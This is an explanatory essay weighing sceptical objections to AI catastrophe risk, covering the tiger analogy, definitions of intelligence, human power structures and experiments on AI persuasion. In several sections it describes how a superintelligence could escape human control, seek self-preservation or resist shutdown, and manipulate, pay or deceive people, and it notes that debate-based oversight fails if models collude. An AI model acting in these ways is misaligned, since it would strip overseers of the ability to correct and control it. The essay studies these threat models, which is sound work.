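# Would advanced AI be harmless? The arguments about control, goals and indifference

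## The three objections and the standard replies

Computer scientists, philosophers and policymakers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. The dispute is mostly about superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one, though some companies openly aim to. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that the founders of the start-up Recursive promise "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on their website.

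People who doubt the danger often give one of three reasons. The control objection is that machines cannot control people, because a program has no hands and runs on hardware that people own and can switch off. The goal objection is that machines have no goals of their own, and that a cleverer program no more wants things than a calculator does. The malice objection is that machines bear people no ill will, and that murderous robots are fiction.

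The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* contains the standard replies to all three objections, and each reply is a comparison. The Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The Institute answers the control objection with the tiger analogy. It points out that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and concludes that if humans stop being the smartest beings on the planet, "it's possible that we might also cede control". It adds that a superintelligence would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay or manipulate people to act for it.

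The standard reply to the objection that machines cannot have goals uses the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's behaviour is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and a person being chased by one would take little comfort from the objection. The Institute claims only that machines have goals in this "narrow sense".

The reply to the malice objection differs from the others because the Institute agrees that malice is beside the point. It calls the fear of evil machines a red herring and says the concern is competence. In the anthill analogy, people who build a hydroelectric dam do not generally hate ants, but if there is an anthill on the site, the ants drown. A powerful agent can likewise destroy weaker beings without malice.

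### Hawking and the teacher

The anthill also appears in answers that the physicist Stephen Hawking, a member of the Institute's scientific advisory board, gave to Reddit users in October 2015, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). The question came from a teacher of AI and robotics whose classes kept ending in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher thought that the media overstate the danger and that the real problem with AI is that, like any complex code nobody fully understands, it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Software, the teacher wrote, has "no motives, no sentience, and no evil morality", and only tries, "ruthlessly", to optimise a function that humans wrote.

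Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry. He said the real risk is the AI's competence. A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be "in trouble" if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to people who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project, even though they have no malice toward the ants.

The teacher and Hawking disagreed less than it appears. The teacher denied that AI has motives or feelings, but a system that ruthlessly optimises a function is already steering towards something, and Hawking's answer assumes nothing more. They differ over the words "that we ourselves wrote". The teacher found it reassuring that humans write the function, while Hawking found little reassurance in this because people may write down a function that differs from what they want.

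### Terms

Several technical terms exist because of that gap between what people write down and what they want. An objective is the quantity that designers set a system, or a training process, to maximise. A goal, in the behavioural sense, is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards across changing circumstances, whether or not it is conscious. The missile has a goal in this sense because it turns when the aircraft turns. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on an outcome. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from what its designers, or the people it affects, want.

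An AI's objective can differ from its goals, and this difference matters in practice for current AI. The best-known systems are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This later training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a higher score more likely. Developers choose the score, so it is an objective, but they do not directly write the model's goals, which are whatever it ends up steering towards.

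Two claims about goals often come up in this debate. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Hawking came close to it when he told another questioner that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks only because it helps achieve another goal, as a traveller seeks a ticket. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same instrumental goals, especially survival and resources, are useful for very different final goals. Hawking credited this idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

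### Means, direction and harm

Each objection applies to a different step in the case for danger. An AI can cause a disaster by its own actions only if it is able to harm people on a large scale (means), it steers towards some outcome (direction), and its course towards that outcome hurts people (harm). The control objection is that an AI would lack the means, the goal objection is that it would lack direction, and the malice objection is that its course would not cause harm.

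Safety researchers divide the problem in much the same way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. It recommends assessing an AI's capabilities for undermining control separately from its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses those capabilities against its developers' wishes. Capabilities correspond to means, and propensities cover much of direction. According to the document, AI at the time was not capable enough for a loss of control to occur.

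A disaster of this kind requires every step, so a single sound objection would rule it out, and anyone defending the case for danger has to answer all three. For example, the sceptic can lose the arguments about tigers and missiles and still be right if the malice objection holds.

But even if an objection is sound, it blocks only this route to harm. If a terrorist uses an AI to design a weapon, the terrorist supplies the direction and the malice, so the AI needs neither. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three other sceptical arguments, including a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", and notes that scepticism has received little rigorous academic treatment.

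None of the steps involves consciousness. They concern what a system can do (means), how it behaves (direction) and what happens to people (harm). In the Institute's example, it makes no difference to a person hit by a driverless car whether the car has experiences. Consciousness could perhaps change how a machine behaves, for example by giving it sympathy or resentment, but the account already covers behaviour. Whether a conscious AI would deserve moral consideration is a separate question.

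### Rebutting an objection and proving a risk

In their everyday form, the objections are claims of impossibility, such as that machines *cannot* control people or *cannot* have goals. A single counterexample can refute such a claim, which is why such short replies can work. If the missile has a goal in the relevant sense, then "machines cannot have goals" is false in that sense, even if few machines resemble missiles.

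What the refutation leaves behind is a possibility. A little notation makes the difference plain. Write M, D and H for means, direction and harm. The probability of disaster by this route is then

P(M) × P(D given M) × P(H given M and D).

A sceptic who says "cannot" sets one of these factors to zero, which makes the product zero. A successful reply shows that the factor is above zero, but not how far above. If each factor were 90%, the product would be about 73%. At 50% each it would be 12.5%, and at 10% each it would be 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrations, but every reply succeeds in all three cases, and the cases justify very different levels of worry. A sceptic can also argue only that one of the factors is very small, and comparisons with tigers and ants are much weaker against that claim.

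The Institute's wording fits the weaker conclusion. It says humans "might" cede control, and elsewhere on the page it argues that people can support "a modest investment in AI safety research" without thinking the risks are high. A non-negligible risk is enough, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Some sceptics set a much higher standard of proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's position as holding that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that claims that AI will destroy humanity are extraordinary and lack testable hypotheses. By that standard, rebutting an objection does little to show that AI is dangerous. The two standards need not conflict, since they suit different decisions. A small chance of disaster can justify paying for research, but halting an industry would seem to require much more evidence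 about how large that chance is.

### What has changed since 2015

Hawking's answer to the teacher was about machines that were still far off. When another user asked whether he was warning about current developments or the distant future, he said the distant future. The Institute also wrote that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI thought it "at least decades away". As late as October 2023, the 2,778 researchers whom Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047.

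By late 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These developments don't affect the logic of the three objections, which are about machines in general. They do weaken a fourth objection, that the subject is too remote to bother with, and they mean that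 researchers can now check some of the claims on real systems.

### How AI researchers regard the objections

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) presented AI experts with two of the objections, almost word for word. The 111 respondents, mostly academics, rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement put by Field | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
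|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The control and goal objections each have the support of roughly a third of the sample. They are logically separate, but the same people tend to hold both. Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools without goals also tended to think that people could switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool" and contrasts it with a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Field did not test the malice objection.

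Few respondents knew the literature well. 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" the idea, which understates that share.) Among those familiar with the term, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejection of their premises. But the correlations are weak, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had each respondent read a short passage chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, which is weak evidence against the idea that scepticism comes from a lack of exposure.

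The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. At most about ten were safety researchers, and they came largely from the fellowship programme that supported the study, so their averages are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

Interviews better show the reasons behind such answers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they made of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, 55 said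 the same. Those who doubted it mostly said that designers would not give a system an objective with that effect, or that human or machine oversight would prevent trouble.

These counts are biased towards agreement, because anyone who ever said "valid" was counted as agreeing, even if they also said the opposite. Gates has acknowledged that few people accepted the invitation and that this biased the sample. But the invitation did not mention AI safety, which makes it less likely that people accepted because they were already worried.

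The larger surveys have used different questions. Sandkühler and colleagues gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out a request to the letter even when the person meant something else. About 54% of respondents thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

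In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) distrust surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, because they treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use by people. Karanam, a member of the team, quotes one reply in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that amounts to the goal objection, "Nothing, it's just a software." But because the survey asked only for the greatest worry, a researcher can accept every step of the case for danger and still name fraud or unemployment, which are happening already.

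## What the comparison with tigers shows

The Future of Life Institute makes the tiger analogy in two sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Humans control tigers.
2. Humans control tigers because they are smarter, not because they are stronger.
3. The same holds in general: beings much smarter than others can come to control them.
4. A superintelligence would be much smarter than humans.
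5. Therefore a superintelligence could come to control humans.

The conclusion follows only if "smarter" and "control" keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Controlling an animal can mean making it do something in the moment, as a rider controls a horse. It can also mean deciding the fate of its kind, such as where tigers may live and how many there are. A person who meets a tiger alone on a forest path has no control over it, but humanity largely decides what happens to tigers. People fear losing this second kind of control to AI.

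The fourth premise only repeats the definition of a superintelligence. Whether anyone can build one is a separate question. Two claims remain that could be false. The first is that intelligence gave humans their control over tigers, and the second is that it would do the same for any other being with a large enough lead in intelligence.

### Two senses of intelligence

Intelligence can mean the kind of mental skill that exams and IQ tests measure. It can also mean the ability to achieve goals, a definition that applies to machines and animals as well as people.

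The best-known formal version comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examined more than 70 other definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this sentence into a formula:

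Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program can play this role, and so can a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number showing how well things are going, so the goal is part of the environment.
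- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
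- E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.

The agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a weighted sum of its scores in all environments. Simple environments get the most weight because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that try simple explanations first. In one of their environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The main drawback is that nobody can compute K, the measure of an environment's complexity, exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a practical test.

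If "smarter" means better at achieving goals, the third premise is close to true by definition. An agent that achieves its goals in nearly every environment will usually achieve them where people want something else. But a definition gives no information about the world, so all the uncertainty is about whether a given machine is intelligent in this sense. High marks in mathematics and programming don't settle that.

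In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that his definition amounted to a definition of power, and that by this standard "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived".

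The exact formula doesn't have quite this result, because it sums over all environments. A planet full of suspicious, well-armed people is only one of them, and a very complicated one, so an agent could fail there and still score well overall. Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success in a single case. For them, intelligence is choosing what is likely to work given what one knows. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note, so by the 13th round any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so in that round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

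If "smarter" instead means more skilled at mental tasks, the third premise is a factual claim that historical evidence can support or undermine. The definition of superintelligence uses this sense, since it covers nearly all mental tasks. Those include negotiating, planning a campaign and judging whom to trust, so a machine that surpassed the best humans at nearly all of them would be a better politician as well as a better physicist. The two senses of "smarter" differ much more for a machine that is brilliant at code and mediocre with people, and Patel argues that today's training, which aims at economically valuable tasks such as coding, has little to do with power.

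### Pinker's potion

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fear of AI depends on blurring this distinction. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he complains that people treat intelligence as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion" that comes in different amounts. They reason that humans have more of it than animals and have domesticated or exterminated them, so an AI with still more would do the same to humans. Pinker finds this about as sensible as worrying that jet planes will swoop down and seize cattle now that they have overtaken eagles. One of his objections is about goals: being smart is different from wanting to dominate. The other bears directly on the tiger analogy. He argues that intelligence is a "contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, and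 that no quantity of it solves every problem.

Pinker developed the point in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022). He proposed to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. This is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition, except that it doesn't sum performance across environments. Pinker accepted that IQ tests measure something real, but compared IQ to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

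A car with ten times the horsepower may still win the race. The tiger analogy only requires that advantages in many domains add up, so intelligence doesn't have to be a single substance, and human intelligence may well be a bundle of gadgets too. Aaronson avoided definitions in his reply and asked Pinker to imagine an AI that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and supposed that each AI could work with thousands of copies of itself. Such AIs would run rings around people, he wrote, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

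Pinker answered that there were many areas in which Einstein was not brilliant. In the early 1950s Einstein held that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and a machine that gave such advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker added that research has to wait for experiments however fast the researcher thinks, and Aaronson had already granted that his AIs would have limited physical abilities.

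The claim that AI consists of separate gadgets fits today's systems less well than it fit earlier ones. In 2018 Pinker called each system "an idiot savant", and in 2022 he said that no one was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use language models for both, and the same models write software and original mathematical proofs. His remark about Einstein has held up better. Outstanding ability in one field does not bring good judgement in politics, and a machine's skill at proofs does not show that it can run a government.

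### How people came to dominate tigers

Humans have had roughly their present brains for perhaps 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time tigers did well. In *Why the Indian Subcontinent Holds the Key to Global Tiger Recovery*, Mondol, Karanth and Ramakrishnan (2009) used genetic variation among 73 wild tigers to estimate how large the population had once been. Their median estimate is that about 58,000 adult tigers lived in peninsular India before a crash that began around 200 years ago. About 1,000 remained when they wrote, a fall of some 98%. The estimate of the original population is very uncertain, ranging from about 7,400 to about 377,500, but even the lowest figure implies that most of the tigers disappeared.

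Other estimates show the same trend. The naturalist E. P. Gee, cited in Mitra's *Shooting Tigers in Early 20th-Century India* (2018), thought that India had around 40,000 tigers at the start of the twentieth century and 4,000 by 1964. Ng (2025) reports that the worldwide population fell from around 100,000 a century ago to between 3,700 and 5,500. The older numbers are little better than guesses. National Geographic's *How Many Tigers Are There Really?* (2016) explains that India used to count tigers by their paw prints and droppings, which often meant counting the same animal several times. When officials switched to camera traps, the country's tiger count fell by 60% in five years, mostly because the earlier totals had been far too high.

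Tigers have killed many people despite being less intelligent than them. A single tiger, the Champawat man-eater, killed 435 people in Nepal and India, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Tigers at the Gate*. Even where the British ruled, tigers killed 928 people in 1886 alone, according to *Snakes*, an 1888 notice taken from the *Times of India*. *Man-Eating Tigers*, a note of 1860, says that tigers in Johore, at the tip of the Malay peninsula, had reportedly carried off 1,500 Chinese inhabitants since January 1859, and that it had become hard to find labourers willing to work there.

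Organisation, backed by guns, defeated the tigers. The East India Company paid rewards for dead tigers. Elgood's *How East India Company introduced rewards for killing India's 'dangerous vermin' tigers* describes how British officers in the early nineteenth century also received money to cut back the jungle for fifty yards on either side of a road. Mitra cites a common estimate, taken from the historian Mahesh Rangarajan, that hunters killed 80,000 tigers between 1875 and 1925. That averages 1,600 a year, which fits the official counts of 1,855 in 1885 and 1,464 in 1886. Most observers blamed the drop between those two years on rewards too small to persuade local hunters to go after dangerous animals. The rich hunted for sport, and in 1911 King George V killed 39 tigers on one trip to Nepal.

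Hunters also shot deer and other tiger prey, and farms replaced forest. *Bringing the Tiger Back from the Brink*, a 2010 conservation paper, attributes the decline in most countries mainly to overhunting, with habitat loss important in some places.

No hunter in this story invented the rifle, or the steel, gunpowder, money and administration it depended on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance much more to accumulated culture, which people learn from one another and improve over generations, than to individual cleverness. He illustrates this with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating a local plant, nardoo, because they had not learned how Aboriginal people made it safe to eat. Henrich also discusses tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees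 and orangutans on problems of space, number and cause, but far better at learning by watching someone else.

This history makes the second premise only half right. Individual human brainpower hardly changed while tigers went from flourishing to collapse, so it cannot by itself explain the collapse. But tigers could never have built up a similar culture, largely because their minds differ from human minds. Greater intelligence gave people the capacity for control, but gaining actual control took many thousands of years of cultural accumulation and then a couple of centuries of shooting tigers.

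A language model learns from a large share of what people have written down, so it acquires in months much of the knowledge that humanity took millennia to build. The long time humans took to gain power over tigers is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would need to gain power over humans. But people would still have that knowledge too. Tigers never had rifles or writing, whereas people facing a hostile AI would have every tool they have now, along with other AIs.

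The first premise is true of tigers as a species but often false of individual tigers, because human control over them is still far from complete. *Human–Tiger Conflict in and Around Chitwan–Parsa National Parks* counted 80 attacks on people around two Nepalese parks in the ten years to 2024, and casualties rose from 4.6 a year in the first half of the decade to 11.4 in the second. The species has recovered because people decided that it should. India banned tiger hunting in about 1972 and set up reserves. The conservation group WWF estimates that the number of wild tigers worldwide rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to about 5,700 in 2025, according to Demokraatti's *WWF* (2026), a Finnish news report.

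### Cats and emus

*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the software developer Maciej Cegłowski published by Idle Words, offers two counterexamples to the claim that intelligence brings control. In the first, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He is far more intelligent than the cat and can study feline psychology for as long as he likes, but if the cat refuses, he can do nothing. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair, and replies that an AI on a server would have no body either and would have to talk people into things. He then replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein can grab the cat, but he would be using brute force rather than intelligence, and the cat could do "pretty well for itself".

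Cat owners do get their cats to the vet. They use accumulated knowledge about cats, leaving the carrier out for a week with food in it, wrapping the cat in a towel or asking for a sedative. Hawking would presumably have asked somebody to help. Even a cat that wins the fight over the carrier still lives in a house that someone else chose, and someone may have had it neutered. Cegłowski's examples refute the idea that a more intelligent being can always get its way immediately and by talk alone, but not the idea that it can control the conditions in which others live.

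His point about the server is more serious, because it concerns the position an AI would start from. But people differ from cats in ways that help both sides. They understand language, so an AI can bargain with them, lie to them or pay them. An AI trained on human writing also knows far more about people than Hawking could know about being a cat. People, for their part, can suspect a plot, warn each other and cut the power.

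Cegłowski's last example is the Emu War. As he tells it, Australia sent troops with machine guns in the 1930s to massacre emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered and "melted into the landscape", and the humans lost. The real campaign, in Western Australia in late 1932, was smaller, with a handful of soldiers and two machine guns. By their commander's count, they killed just under 1,000 emus out of perhaps 20,000.

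The authorities then fell back on bounties, and in six months of 1934 hunters claimed bounties on about 57,000 emus. As with the tigers, paying many people to hunt worked better than a single clever operation. Long fences later helped to keep the birds off farmland. Emus remain common on the mainland, but the farmers wanted to save their wheat and didn't need to exterminate the species. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, the local emus died out early in the nineteenth century, after sealers and settlers arrived, without any organised campaign against them. A contest that lasts a few weeks is weak evidence about who prevails over decades, although a few weeks might matter a great deal to people trying to stop an AI before it has built anything.

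### Do the smartest people rule?

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, argued that the debate about AI wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He said that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". LeCun expects AI to surpass humans in every domain, but he expects humans to remain in charge because they will design it to resemble a brilliant member of staff who has no wish to lead.

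Patel makes a related argument that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but thinks people misunderstand where power comes from. Games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning, but power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. "The physicists are not running the world", Patel writes, and he suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to skill at abstract thinking than to height.

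Sweden has unusually good data on this question because for decades nearly all young men there took a test of cognitive ability when they enlisted for military service. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (*Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, 2018) linked the results for more than a million men to records of who later ran a company. Chief executives scored above the population average in cognitive ability, in a psychologist's rating of their character, and in height, and the differences were larger in larger companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined, which is high but not rare. For every head of a large company, more than a hundred men in managerial jobs had a better combination of traits than that median chief executive but never ran a large company.

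Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish local politicians and members of parliament were on average clearly more able than the people they represented, even when compared with others from similar families. So measured ability helps people into positions of power, contrary to the strongest reading of LeCun's argument. But it works more like an entry requirement than a ranking, and much else decides who gets the job, which is close to what Patel believes. The ability scores come from military enlistment and cover only men, and the leaders studied held office in a peaceful democracy, so the study is little help in explaining how someone like Stalin gains power.

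Even if we knew that the smartest people don't rule, we would learn little about humans and tigers, because differences among humans are small beside those between humans and other animals. Similarly, height only modestly predicts who scores most in a professional basketball league, because almost all the players are tall, but a team of six-year-olds would still lose every game. A chief executive of average ability can manage an exceptional engineer because they share a language and most of what they know, so the executive can follow the engineer's explanation well enough to judge it, which a tiger could not do.

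The clever staff also obey for reasons that may not carry over to machines. They need their salaries, the law protects the employer's property, and if one of them attempted a coup, the others would probably refuse to join in. Each is one person among many of similar ability. Even so, human subordinates sometimes take control when they can place enough allies. Stalin rose through the post of general secretary of the party, an administrative job his rivals thought unimportant, and used it to fill the organisation with people loyal to him.

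Adam Elkus extends the point about cooperation in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the difficulties that plans meet in practice, and argues that other people are the greatest source of it. Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone, and depended on informants and officials who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that only the humans meet with friction in stories of AI takeover, though he grants that this doesn't refute the stories.

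Some of Putin's trouble came from having to rely on subordinates with their own interests. An AI could avoid much of that by working through copies of itself, and this is the main difference between a clever machine and a clever person. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that humans need many different people to achieve anything large, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. One AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's instinct for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same ends. Once developers train a skill into a model, every copy has it from then on, while a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate and eventually retires.

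Copies also share blind spots, so a thousand copies of a system that misjudges people will misjudge them in the same way. In his account of culture, Henrich gives much of the credit to the mixing of ideas from people who think differently. Whether the copies would work towards a common end depends on their goals.

Patel thinks intelligence matters most in groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. (The second correlation is hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford the schooling and health care that raise test scores.) His historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel concludes that automated firms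 will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and that this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. His argument is a good one against the single-AI scenario, but it gives no reason to expect people to stay in charge, because people who lose a competition to automated firms lose influence even if nobody plotted against them.

### When the less intelligent are in charge

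Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, reverses the tiger analogy by asking for examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He finds hardly any. The exception he gives is a baby, which controls its mother by crying. Evolution gave mothers a strong urge to respond, so this control depends on what the more intelligent party cares about.

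Hinton's observation is true of the natural world but may prove less than it seems to. Tigers did not design humans, choose what they would learn, test them for years or keep the only power switch. No other animal has had the chance to control a more intelligent being in this way either, which partly explains why there are so few examples of it. LeCun's confidence that people will design AI to be deferential depends on this difference between tigers and AI designers. It also assumes that designers can reliably produce the character they intend, an assumption the comparison with tigers can neither confirm nor rule out.

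Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers a different counterexample to Hinton. States and large companies combine the knowledge of thousands or millions of people and can do things no individual could. In that sense they are already superhuman, yet people govern them, if imperfectly. Bowkis admits that this control is indirect, because individuals restrain a powerful organisation mostly by getting another one to act, as when the European Union passes laws against misinformation on social media or one state imposes sanctions on another. These methods sometimes fail, and a state can still start a war.

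Bowkis therefore proposes using AIs to check other AIs. In a scheme called debate, two equally capable models argue against each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining one. Bowkis notes that the judge may be unable to follow the argument. The scheme also fails if the models cooperate against the judge.

States and firms are easier to restrain than a superintelligence would be, because they are made of people. A company cannot think much faster than its employees, and employees can leak documents, go on strike or refuse an order. Armies have brought down governments by refusing to shoot. The automated firms that Patel expects would have fewer employees, and the more work a firm hands over to AI, the less people can restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

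## How software could gain influence over people, and what limits it

Powerful people rarely act with their own hands. A president orders an air strike by speaking, and an investor can close a factory on another continent by signing a document, because other people carry out their wishes. Software would also rely on people, and on any machines they have connected to it. The control objection, which relies partly on a program's lack of a body, therefore holds only if software could not get that help.

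An AI might get help by persuading people, paying them or inventing something they need. Whether it would seek influence depends on its goals, but people might give it authority because it does useful work, even if it seeks nothing.

### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

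The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
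| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

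The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. The AI seems to have persuaded people by quickly making many claims, some of them false, rather than by anything like hypnosis.

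Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in conditions closer to everyday life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

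The two experiments are compatible. The open conversation resembled the ones that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, and this format persuaded people in both experiments. The covert chatbot, however, had to wait for its subject to come up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues made sure people received the messages by paying them to take part, and they acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey.

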